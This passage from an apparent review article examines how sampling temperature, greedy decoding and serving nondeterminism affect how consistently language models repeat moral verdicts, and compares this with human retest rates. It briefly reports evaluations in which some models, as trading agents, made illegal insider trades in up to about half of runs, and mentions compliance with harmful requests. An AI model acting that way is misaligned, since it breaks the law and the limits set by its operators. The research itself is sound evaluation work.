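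| 0.99 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

Temperature makes the biggest difference on questions that are neither easy nor perfectly balanced. A study made up mostly of easy questions, or one of perfectly balanced questions, will therefore find little effect of temperature.

Larsen's results differ by topic, much as one would expect from the table. Across all 20 answers to each request, Llama 3.1 8B gave its most common type of answer an average of 99% of the time on requests about self-harm, but only 57% of the time on requests for copyrighted text. It complied with 46% of the requests for copyrighted text. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The comparison is rough, since Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and only 15 were about self-harm.

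### Ratings after written reasoning

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The statements cover impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help everyone equally even at a cost to ourselves, and instrumental harm, the idea that harming some people is acceptable if it benefits more. The models reasoned in writing and then rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Each model rated each statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, at a temperature of 0.5.

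The researchers judged 25 of the 30 measurements consistent (15 models on two topics each), using a cutoff they chose by looking at a histogram of the variances. Each variance pools answers across ten runs, several statements and six versions of the instructions. A model that always strongly agreed with one statement and always strongly disagreed with another would therefore have a high variance without ever changing an answer.

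The researchers repeated the test at temperature 0, which gives a rough idea of how much of the spread came from sampling. The average standard deviation across all 30 measurements was 1.72 points at temperature 0.5 and 1.68 at 0, and the same five measurements missed the cutoff at both temperatures. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from differences between statements and instructions, so the finding that 25 of 30 measurements met the cutoff is very little evidence of how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt.

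The average ratings did not move much either. Of the 25 consistent measurements, 20 shifted by a quarter of a point or less between the two temperatures. The largest shift was in Gemini Pro 1.0's average for instrumental harm, which fell from 2.34 at temperature 0 to 1.65 at 0.5.

### When temperature changes what a model does

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) used a published scenario in which a model working as a trading agent can make an illegal insider trade. The study ran seven models 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its rates measure the models' actions, which may differ from their moral verdicts, since a model might call insider trading wrong and still place the trade.

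Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B essentially never traded illegally at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5.3% at 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, then declined. Testing DeepSeek only at 0 would therefore suggest that it rarely breaks the law, even though it did so in more than half of runs at 0.6.

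DeepSeek's rate rose past 50% and then fell again as the temperature increased, probably because the outcome depended on many successive draws. In a single two-way choice, raising the temperature moves the probability of the less likely answer towards 50%, but never past it or back down.

Suppose that a model writes out its plan, and that at ten points the next word could commit it to the illegal trade. If each point has a 7% chance of doing so at temperature 1, the model will trade in 1 − 0.93^10, or 52%, of runs. At temperature 0.5 the power formula cuts the 7% to 0.56%, and the model trades in 5% of runs. With greedy decoding it never trades, because the word that leads to the trade is never the most probable one. Many small chances can therefore make an outcome common. This does not explain the decline above temperature 0.6, which may occur because draws at high temperatures lead the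 plan away from the trade again.

Libert and colleagues also ran the same settings six times and found that the trading rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points from run to run, whatever the temperature. They take this as evidence against the assumption that temperature 0 makes an evaluation reproducible. They are right, but this variation is weak evidence. If the 3 to 10 points are the gap between the highest and lowest of the six rates, chance alone would produce about the same gap. With 300 attempts per run, it would average around 7 points for a true rate of 50% and 3 points for a true rate of 5%. DeepSeek's 5.3% rate at temperature 0 is better evidence, because it means that 16 of 300 attempts at the same prompt ended differently from the rest, which could not happen if the model had produced the same text every time.

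### Why the average shifts too

Even with one-word answers, temperature can change the average verdict as well as its spread. If a model at temperature 1 has a 70% chance of saying "No" to each of nine dilemmas and a 30% chance of saying "No" to a tenth, it says "No" 66% of the time on average. The average rises to 78% at temperature 0.5 and 90% with greedy decoding. The more likely answer to each dilemma stays the same, but a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer to an even split. If five dilemmas had a 70% chance of "No" and five had a 30% chance, the average would stay at 50%.

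Average ratings can shift with temperature for a similar reason. If a model at temperature 1 gives a rating of 6 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.3, its average rating is 4.5, but greedy decoding gives 6 every time. A comparison of two models, or of a model with people, therefore depends on the temperature even if the researcher takes enough samples to average out the noise.

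Larsen found that models fully complied with the smallest share of harmful requests, 3.0%, at temperature 1. Compliance was already the minority response, so a higher temperature should have made it more common. Larsen's tentative explanation is that the responses had become less coherent and no longer engaged with the request.

### Longer answers

In an early experiment, reported in *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) asked 500 moral questions five times each at various temperatures and scored how similar in meaning the five answers were. Similarity fell as the temperature rose, although it hardly changed when the five prompts were paraphrases of one another. The researchers concluded that moral consistency is a property of the model that sampling settings can't fix. But their score compares whole answers, including the reasons given, so the fall could reflect more varied explanations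 as much as more varied verdicts.

Nair and Wang's *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) studied models' value priorities rather than their verdicts. They asked small models from five families to write ten arguments about each question, starting with the values they prioritized most, and ranked 301 values by how early each tended to appear. They then sampled ten responses at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the rankings. Models generally ranked values more consistently after alignment training, which teaches them to follow human preferences, but the OLMo family was inconsistent throughout.

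Rankings were also more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on survey questions about subjects such as crime and technology. Nair and Wang suggest that models' values are more stable on everyday matters. A simpler explanation may be that the everyday set has 1,360 dilemmas and the survey set has 63 questions, so each value's average position in the survey set is based on fewer arguments. The study shows that long answers vary, but it used only one temperature, so it can't show whether a lower one would make them more consistent.

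### Which models still accept these settings

Similar results across temperatures are evidence of stability only if the temperature setting took effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its API accepted only the default temperature of 1. Some services that pass requests on to several providers drop unsupported settings without reporting an error. If that happened in the insider-trading experiment, GPT-5's results for all 11 temperatures were produced at the default. GPT-5 would still have made no trades, but the experiment would not show whether temperature affects its decisions.

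In 2025, Anthropic's interface did not allow changes to the temperature while a Claude model's extended thinking was on, and it offered no seed setting. Some newer models do accept a temperature setting. Libert and colleagues used 0.7 for nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their main study. The rules differ between models and reasoning settings and can change with each release, so researchers have to check them for the exact configuration they use.

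Where the temperature is fixed, researchers can still send the same prompt many times and measure the flip rate at the default, as Huang did at temperature 1. That rate is also the one that matters to anyone using the model through the same interface. But researchers can't measure how the rate would change at another setting. For one-word answers, they can only estimate the change. By the power formula, a model that says "No" 90% of the time at temperature 1 would say it 99% of the time at 0.5, but nobody can test this. There is no such prediction for a model that reasons before answering.

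Researchers can still choose every setting on open-weight models, because they can run them on their own machines. The seed evidence therefore comes from open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, and Larsen cautions that larger ones may behave differently.

If a provider accepts a temperature setting, a researcher can check that it works by sending a question with a one-word answer 100 times at each of two temperatures. Answers that split 70 to 30 at temperature 1 should split about 97 to 3 at 0.25. If they still split 70 to 30, the service is probably not applying the setting.

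## Does greedy decoding remove instability or hide it?

Greedy decoding removes most of the variation from a model's answers, but it does not change the underlying probabilities. A verdict that is only slightly more probable than the alternative then looks the same as one that is much more probable.

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 on one dilemma and 0.99 on another, with "Yes" taking the rest. The power formula gives these flip rates:

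| Temperature | "No" at 0.6 | "No" at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 43% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the model answers "No" to the first dilemma 88% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the exponent in the formula grows without limit, so the probability of the leading answer approaches 1, however small its lead. A lead of 0.501 to 0.499 produces "No" only 60% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, but every time under greedy decoding.

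A researcher who sends each dilemma 100 times with greedy decoding should get 200 identical answers. At temperature 1, about 60 of the 100 answers to one dilemma would be "No", compared with about 99 for the other.

### When the greedy verdict is the minority verdict

In that example, greedy decoding at least picks the model's most frequent verdict. It may not do so when the model reasons before answering. Suppose a model responds to the footbridge dilemma with one of three lines of reasoning. With probability 0.4, it starts from the five lives and concludes "Yes". With probability 0.3, it starts from the wrongness of using a person as a tool, and with probability 0.3, from the wrongness of killing. Both of these lead to "No".

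Greedy decoding always follows the line with probability 0.4, so its answer is always "Yes". At temperature 1, 60% of the answers are "No". If the temperature affects only the choice between the three lines, the share of "Yes" answers rises from 40% at temperature 1 to 47% at 0.5, 68% at 0.2 and 90% at 0.1. The majority verdict changes from "No" to "Yes" when the temperature falls below about 0.4.

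Even a one-word answer can go wrong like this if the model can write the same verdict in more than one way. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.25, greedy decoding outputs "Yes", although "No" and "no" have a combined probability of 0.60.

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the most probable text, because it picks the most probable token at each step without considering what follows. Suppose the opening word "Five" has a probability of 0.55 and two equally likely continuations, while "Pushing" has a probability of 0.45 and only one continuation. Greedy decoding picks "Five" and produces a text with probability 0.275, even though the text starting with "Pushing" has probability 0.45.

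In the insider-trading experiment by Libert and colleagues, the greedy choice may differ from the majority choice under sampling. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5% of runs at temperature 0 and 53% at 0.6, so its usual behaviour at 0 occurred in at most about half of runs at 0.6. But the experiment measured actions, and none of the repeat studies described so far reports how often greedy and majority verdicts differ on moral dilemmas. To measure this, a researcher would need the greedy verdict and a large sample of verdicts from the same model on the same items.

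### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat itself

With greedy decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because of serving nondeterminism.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 4 and 4 to 1,230. If it adds them one at a time, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits.

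Generating a token involves a very large number of such sums. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel, in an order that depends on how the hardware schedules them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and argues that it is incomplete. When the company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

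According to the company, a server groups requests from different users into batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up each sum. Your answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The server would produce the same outputs if it received the same set of requests, but no user sees or controls what the others send.

The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit this account and their own equally well. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). Changing any of these can change the order of the additions without any randomness in the hardware.

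Rounding errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two runs that produced identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. Counting only these two tokens, "know" fell from 53% to 50%. A shift of that size could reverse a one-word verdict that had a probability of 0.53, but not one that had 0.6. Because the example is meant to show a token changing, it probably overstates the typical shift.

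Rounding can change a one-word verdict at only one token, but it can change a long chain of reasoning at any of thousands. If rounding changed one token in every 2,000, two 100-token answers would diverge about 5% of the time, and two 5,000-token answers about 92% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties are common in models trained to reason at length. One such model, run in BF16, produced different text under different configurations on more than 90% of 500 maths problems. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the text differed on only 2.2%, but FP32 takes twice the memory and time.

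Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer. The model's accuracy on those 500 problems had a standard deviation of only one percentage point across the configurations, although changes from right to wrong may have offset changes from wrong to right. On a set of 30 harder problems, the standard deviation was nine points, or nearly three problems.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, for Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct.

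After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short texts in a separate test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach. Such software would also make a verdict with a probability of 0.501 repeat every time, removing the occasional change of answer that might have revealed a near-tie.

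### How much do answers vary at temperature 0?

The clearest measurements come from tasks other than moral judgment. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The table shows results for three of their eight tasks, with a few example questions in each prompt.

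| Task | Options | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path end where it began? | 2 | 96% | 99.6% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| European history | 4 | 95% | 81% | 82% | 73% | 55% |
| College maths | 4 | 89% | 50% | 22% | 25% | 7% |

*Share of questions on which all ten answers were the same*

If ten answers to a question are not all the same, at least 9 of their 45 pairs disagree. GPT-4o's flip rate on college maths was therefore at least 10%, even though its settings should have made the rate zero. On the path task, which most resembles a "should" or "should not" verdict, the least consistent model had a flip rate of only 3% to 8%.

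The models' wording varied more than their answers did. On the college maths questions, GPT-4o never wrote the same text all ten times, but on half of them it chose the same option all ten times. Longer outputs were less stable, as we would expect if every token is a chance to diverge. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were fully repeatable. This suggests that the variation came from the serving systems and not from the model. All five models are now old, however, and services may have changed.

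*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes the variation that remains at temperature 0 as insignificant. The text of the outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but when another model judged whether they meant the same thing, more than 99% matched. The conclusion is fair for data processing, where most questions have a definite answer that a model can phrase in several ways. But when a model's answer to a dilemma changes from "Yes" to "No", the meaning changes too.

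A more recent study, *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tested models on depression screening, which is not a moral task either. The models received Chinese students' scores on several psychological questionnaires and estimated the probability that each student would exceed the cut-off on another, the Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS). Software turned any estimate of 0.5 or more into a positive result.

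The researchers sent 400 cases to each of two models five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.1. GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent on 15.5% of cases at 0 and 16.5% at 0.1, a difference well within the margin of error. With five answers per case, the 15.5% figure corresponds to a flip rate of 6% to 9%. Gemini 3 Flash was inconsistent on 1.0% of cases at 0 and 0.8% at 0.1.

Under the power formula, sampling at 0.1 should add little variation except when the top options are almost equally likely. We would therefore expect nearly equal rates at 0 and 0.1 if serving nondeterminism caused most of GPT-5.4 mini's instability. We would also expect them if the service had ignored the temperature setting, in which case the results would show nothing about greedy decoding.

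The unstable cases were mostly close to the cut-off. In a larger test with ten calls per student at temperature 0.1, GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent on all 47 students whose median estimate was within 0.05 of the cut-off, but on only 51 of the 1,497 students at least 0.20 away from it. Similarly, a small change in a moral rating near the midpoint of a scale can reverse the verdict.

Taking the majority of ten answers hardly improved GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy. It scored 0.734 on a standard measure, compared with an average of 0.730 for single answers, and the difference could be due to chance. So the instability changed individual students' results without making the model noticeably worse overall.

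### Does the stability survive rewording?

The SaGE experiment suggests that greedy decoding doesn't remove a model's instability. Lowering the temperature made repeated answers to the same question more alike but hardly affected consistency when the question was reworded, which should also have improved if the instability were gone.

Suppose a model's probability of answering "No" to five wordings of one dilemma is 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.48 and 0.52. Greedy decoding gives "No" for three of the wordings and "Yes" for the other two.

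| | Same wording twice | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate at temperature 1 | 49% | 50% |
| Flip rate with greedy decoding | 0% | 60% |

Greedy decoding makes the model perfectly consistent when a dilemma is repeated in the same wording, but slightly less consistent between wordings. The uncertainty remains, but as sensitivity to phrasing. On dilemmas where every wording strongly favours the same verdict, greedy decoding would make the model consistent both within and between wordings.

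The SaGE result is weaker evidence than Bonagiri and colleagues take it to be. Their score compares whole answers instead of verdicts, and paraphrases add variation at every temperature, which could hide a modest benefit from lowering it. The models also dated from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

Adding a relevant rule of thumb to the prompt did help, raising GPT-3.5's consistency score across paraphrases by 15% to 25%, depending on which of two baseline figures in the paper is correct. Some of the improvement may have come from adding the same sentence to every prompt, which makes the prompts more alike. But a rule can change the model's probabilities, whereas greedy decoding only changes how the next word is chosen from them.

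### The case for a fixed verdict

Operators may have good reason to ignore answers that their model never gives. Suppose a hospital uses greedy decoding on a reliable server to help decide which patient gets a kidney. If the model assigns "No" a probability of 0.6 for a patient's file, the 40% chance of "Yes" never affects the result. Two patients with identical files get the same result, and an auditor can reproduce it. Sampling at temperature 1 would give those two patients different results nearly half the time, which is hard to defend.

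In this setting, greedy decoding is better described as removing instability than as hiding it. If a respondent is a particular model version with a particular prompt and temperature, a greedily decoded model is a very consistent respondent. The answers the same model would give at temperature 1 come from a different respondent, so they don't show that this one is inconsistent.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a single fixed output hides the model's uncertainty, and that testing only greedy outputs underestimates the risk of rare but dangerous ones. DeepSeek's illegal trades fit this argument. The uncertainty also matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the model leans utilitarian, because a model that gives the utilitarian answer with probability 0.501 has almost no leaning.

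Joshi and colleagues go too far when they extend this argument to deterministic computation in general. They first distinguish deliberate sampling from serving nondeterminism, but their objections to "deterministic inference" are mostly objections to taking only one answer. Software that removes the effect of batching can still sample at temperature 1 with a different seed each time. The model would still answer "No" 60% of the time, and anyone could replay each answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend distributional reproducibility, meaning that the shares of different outputs stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Deterministic software makes that easier to achieve. They also accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits.

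Real cases are rarely described in identical words, which weakens the fairness argument for greedy decoding. Two doctors could describe the same patient differently and get opposite verdicts, as in the example with five wordings. A hospital could reduce this problem by entering every case in a standard form. Greedy decoding would then guarantee the same verdict for patients with the same entries, which is closer to what fairness requires.

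An organisation can also give consistent verdicts without a deterministic model. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process that uses it, and argues that the process can be controlled even if not every model run is repeatable. The hospital could, for instance, save its first verdict on each type of case and reuse it. If that verdict came from a single sample, there would be a 40% chance that it was the one the model gives less often. Greedy decoding avoids this randomness, but if the model reasons first, it can give the less common verdict every time.

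### What token probabilities can and cannot show

Some services, and all open-weight models, let a researcher see the probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the chosen one. For one-word verdicts, a single call can therefore show whether a "No" had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Greedy decoding returns "No" in both cases, so detecting the difference from the answers alone takes repeated sampling.

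The researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same verdict. If "No" has 0.45, "no" 0.15 and "Yes" 0.38, and the other 0.02 goes to tokens that aren't verdicts, the model's share of "No" is 0.60 / 0.98, or 61%. If the excluded tokens had much of the probability, the model would often be refusing or starting a longer reply, and the 61% would describe only some of its behaviour. Rounding also makes the probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so a reading of 0.51 doesn't prove that "No" is ahead.

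Token probabilities are much less informative when the model reasons before its verdict, because the verdict then depends on the argument it has just written. If it has written that killing one person to save five is justified, the probability of "Yes" may be 0.99, even if that argument was unlikely. In the example with three lines of reasoning, a researcher who looked only at the final token would see near-certainty in every run, although the model says "Yes" in only 40% of runs.

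The overall probability of a verdict is a sum over every text the model might write first:

P("Yes") = Σ P(r) × P("Yes" given r)

Here r runs over all possible pieces of reasoning. If there were only three, the sum would be (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.4. A real model can produce far too many to list, and the verdict token's probability gives only the last factor in one term of the sum.

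Asking for the verdict before the reasoning makes the token probability meaningful again, but only as a measure of how the model answers without reasoning first. A model that says "No" at once might say "Yes" after working through the case, just as a person's first reaction can differ from their considered view. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. In the depression study, the models wrote their estimates as part of their answers, and GPT-5.4 mini's varied enough between calls to move students across the cut-off. To find out how often a model that reasons first will say "Yes", a researcher has to have it write complete answers many times, at the temperature people will use, and count the verdicts.

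## Are models more consistent than people?

According to published figures, most models repeat their moral verdicts more often than people do. This advantage largely disappears when models and people give ratings instead of choosing a side. No published study seems to have tested people and models on the same items in the same way.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the flip rate for each group. "Converted" marks figures calculated from a study's results but not reported in the study. The human rows use data from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (sacrificial dilemmas) and Boerstler and colleagues (kidney patients), and the model rows use data from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (everyday conflicts) and Huang (20 dilemmas).

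| Respondent and items | Flip rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People, sacrificial dilemmas, changes of side only | 14% | Published |
| People, same dilemmas, "neither" as a third verdict | 25% | Converted |
| People, three hard kidney pairs | 17–20% | Converted |
| People, three easy kidney pairs | 1–2% | Converted |
| Four models, everyday conflicts, temperature 0.4 | 2.6–8.9% | Converted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 dilemmas, temperature 1 | 1.2% | Published |
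| Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 dilemmas, temperature 1 | 2.5% | Published |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 20 dilemmas, temperature 1 | 14.4% | Published |

The 25% figure is the sum of the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint and the 11% that moved onto or off it. The rates for everyday conflicts come from the two-thirds rule.

For the kidney pairs, an average stability alone gives only a wide range of possible flip rates. Boerstler and colleagues also report how much stability varied between participants, which narrows it to a single figure:

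average flip rate = 2 × [ m(1 − m) − s² ]

Here m is the average stability and s is its standard deviation across people. For the most evenly split pair, m is 0.864 and s is 0.144, so the flip rate is 2 × (0.1175 − 0.0207), or 19%. The true rates are probably a little higher, because each person gave only about 10 to 20 answers per pair. Correcting for this would raise the flip rates for the hard pairs to between 18% and 23%, or about one in five.

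Six of the seven models changed their verdicts less often than people did on everything except the easy pairs. The seventh, GPT-5.6 Luna, changed its verdicts about as often as people changed sides on the sacrificial dilemmas.

These human rates are averages over many people, though, and roughly a third of participants never changed their answer to a given hard kidney pair. A model that never changed its answer would be more consistent than the average person, but only as consistent as those participants.

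### Ratings narrow the gap

People repeated their exact rating 51% of the time on a seven-point scale. For models, the modal shares that Hosseini and colleagues reported convert to a range of match rates:

| Respondent and question | Points on scale | Chance that two ratings match | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, six sacrificial dilemmas | 7 | 51% | Published shift rate, subtracted from 100% |
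| Models, fault for not getting the kidney | 7 | 49–70% | Converted from a modal share of 73% |
| Models, responsibility for the habit | 7 | 36–59% | Converted from a modal share of 63% |
| Models, responsibility for not getting the kidney | 5 | 43–64% | Converted from a modal share of 68% |
| Models, responsibility for the habit | 5 | 68–82% | Converted from a modal share of 84% |

The rate at which people repeated their rating is within the models' range on one of the seven-point questions and near the bottom of it on the other. Models are clearly more consistent than people only on the five-point question about the habit, and a shorter scale makes it easier to give the same rating twice. People's consistency also depends on the dilemma. They repeated their rating 70% of the time on Transplant, where most were strongly against killing the patient, and 44% of the time on Gas.

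The model ranges describe the median of 19 configurations, so some models were steadier and others less steady.

### Choosing the items can choose the winner

People changed their answers to the hard kidney pairs 19% of the time on average, and to the easy ones 1% of the time. If a researcher tested people on a mixture of the two kinds, their overall rate would depend on the share of hard pairs, and so would any comparison with the seven models' published rates.

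| Share of hard pairs in the test | People's flip rate | Models that change more often than people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 6 of 7 |
| 25% | 6% | 3 of 7 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 of 7 |
| 100% | 19% | None |

The people are the same in every row. The models' rates stay fixed because the models answered other questions, and nobody has retested people on those questions to measure how difficult they are. The table shows that a comparison across different items can produce almost any ranking. It doesn't predict the result of a real test, because a model would presumably also change its answers less often on easy kidney pairs.

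Giving everyone the same items would help, but an item that is hard for one respondent may be easy for another. Huang counted how many of 18 dilemmas were close calls for each model, based on the model's own ratings of the two courses of action. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, had 17 close calls, while Gemini 3 Flash had three. Gemini could therefore look more consistent on identical items just because fewer of them were close calls for it.

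### Other differences between the tests

The two human studies are hard to compare even with each other. In sacrificial dilemmas, people choose between acting and doing nothing, while in the kidney questions they choose between two actions. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that people process these two kinds of choice differently, and they doubt that results from one carry over to the other.

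Measured consistency also depends on which answers are available. Boerstler and colleagues made participants choose a patient. In one test by Hosseini and colleagues, a model could give the kidney to the patient with no unhealthy habit, give it to the other patient or decide at random. Most configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every response. Such a model has a flip rate close to zero, but it might not pick the same patient each time if it had to pick one.

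Between sessions, people's views may drift and they may remember their earlier answers, which doesn't happen with a fixed model version. People also answered slightly altered questions the second time, whereas the models received identical text. The closest model equivalent is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, in which GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 7.3% of the time after small edits to the stories. Some of those edits removed a sentence, which is a bigger change than a new name, and comparing each new answer with a majority hides some of the noise. The 7.3% is therefore only a rough guide to how GPT-4.1 would do on a test like the one people took, but it is well below the human rates for hard items.

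Some models might flip more often than people at a higher temperature. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their four models at temperature 0.4. If we treat each verdict as a single choice between two options, the power formula gives a range for each model's flip rate at temperature 1. The range is 3% to 26% for GPT-4.1 and 9% to 35% for DeepSeek V3. The lower ends assume that a few conflicts are evenly balanced and the rest are settled. The upper ends assume that every conflict is equally uncertain, which is unlikely, but both ranges include the human figures of 14% to 25%.

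### Consistency across different dilemmas

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe models as almost robotically consistent compared with people. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife. Another model then assigned each response to a stage in psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

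Every model had an intraclass correlation above 0.90 across the six dilemmas, but people tend to reason at different stages depending on the subject and the stakes. The researchers conclude that models apply the same style of argument to every problem, and suspect that training on human approval has taught them to sound principled.

Kasat and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so they measured a different kind of consistency than a retest does. People who judge a lifeboat case and a broken promise differently may be responding to real differences between the cases, and they might still give the same two answers if asked again next week.

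The stage also describes the argument, not the verdict. A model could defend pushing the man off the footbridge by appealing to the equal worth of every life, and refuse to push him by appealing to human dignity. Both arguments might count as stage 6, so a model could change its verdict every time and still stay at the same stage. Kasat and colleagues found a related mismatch in some models, which gave high-stage arguments for actions more typical of lower stages.

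The intraclass correlation also depends on the sources of a model's variation, not the amount, so the averages are easier to interpret. Mean stages ranged from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas, and 86% of all responses were at stage 5 or 6. These figures suggest that the models argue in much the same way about different problems.

A fair comparison requires people to answer the same dilemmas twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list two such retests of instruments in Kohlberg's tradition, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.72. A researcher could repeat the six dilemmas with each model and check whether its stage changes more or less often than people's stages do.

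### Scoring a model against a person's own retest

Joon Sung Park and colleagues used human retests differently in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model each person's transcript. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

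The simulations matched 69% of people's answers, while people matched 81% of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 85%, which allows for the answers nobody could be expected to predict because the person would not have repeated them.

This score measures how closely a simulation's answers match a particular person's, not how often the model repeats its own answers. It can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone says "No" to the footbridge dilemma 90% of the time. Two of their own answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always says "No" will match 90% of their answers, which is more often than they match themselves, so it scores 0.90/0.82, or about 110%.

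The score also rises when many people give the same answer. If 70% of people choose the most common answer to each question, a simulation that gives that answer for everyone will match 70% of responses and score 86%. To account for this, Park and colleagues also tested simulations given only a person's demographic details, which scored about 71%.

The score would also depend on what counts as a match. People repeat only 51% of their exact ratings on the sacrificial dilemmas, so a simulation that reproduced 40% of their ratings would score 78% (40 divided by 51). If a match only required taking the same side, the divisor would be about 75%, and the simulation would have to match 59% of verdicts to get the same score.

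### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Some existing studies come close to directly comparing the consistency of models and people. Most of Huang's dilemmas come from an earlier study that reports how often people chose each option, and Huang shows these rates beside the models' ratings. But the rates don't show whether the same person would choose the same option twice. Hosseini and colleagues took their kidney scenarios from a study in which people answered the same questions, and they too compare averages.

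Boerstler and colleagues have collected the human data for a comparison with models, and they publish the full details of the six pairs that participants in Study Two judged up to 20 times.

A researcher could send these pairs to a model 20 times each, shuffling the patients and features as Boerstler and colleagues did, and calculate the model's flip rate the same way as the participants'. The rate would depend on the temperature, so the researcher would need to report results at several temperatures. The pairs may be in some models' training data, which is a reason to add new pairs and test them on new participants.

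### Is it good to be more consistent than people?

People generally want moral judgments to be stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people saw leaders who changed a moral stance as hypocritical and ineffective. If most of the reversals people make within a week are noise, as their data suggest, a respondent without that noise treats identical cases alike and loses nothing of value.

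But a good judge would keep a verdict when nothing relevant has changed and revise it when something has. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also cite studies in which people changed a moral view after hearing a strong counterargument, or after noticing that it conflicted with a principle they held. Repeating an identical question tests whether a judge keeps a verdict, but not whether they would revise it for reasons like these.

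Models can do well on that test and still change their verdicts because of things that shouldn't matter. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models on the everyday conflicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate block of text that developers use to set a model's general behaviour. On a sample of 100 unedited stories, 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sample had more hard cases than the full set, so more verdicts than usual would have changed by chance, but probably far fewer than 39%.

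A model could be more consistent than people when a question is repeated but less consistent when it is reversed. Huang reports that, in the earlier study, models often answered "yes" both when asked whether they approved of an action and when asked whether they opposed it, or "no" both times. This effect was far larger than people's sensitivity to how a question is framed.

Whether a steady verdict exaggerates a model's certainty is harder to decide. Huang fitted a curve linking a model's ratings of the two courses of action to the one it chooses. Leaving out the effects of framing, it is:

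P(higher-rated action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

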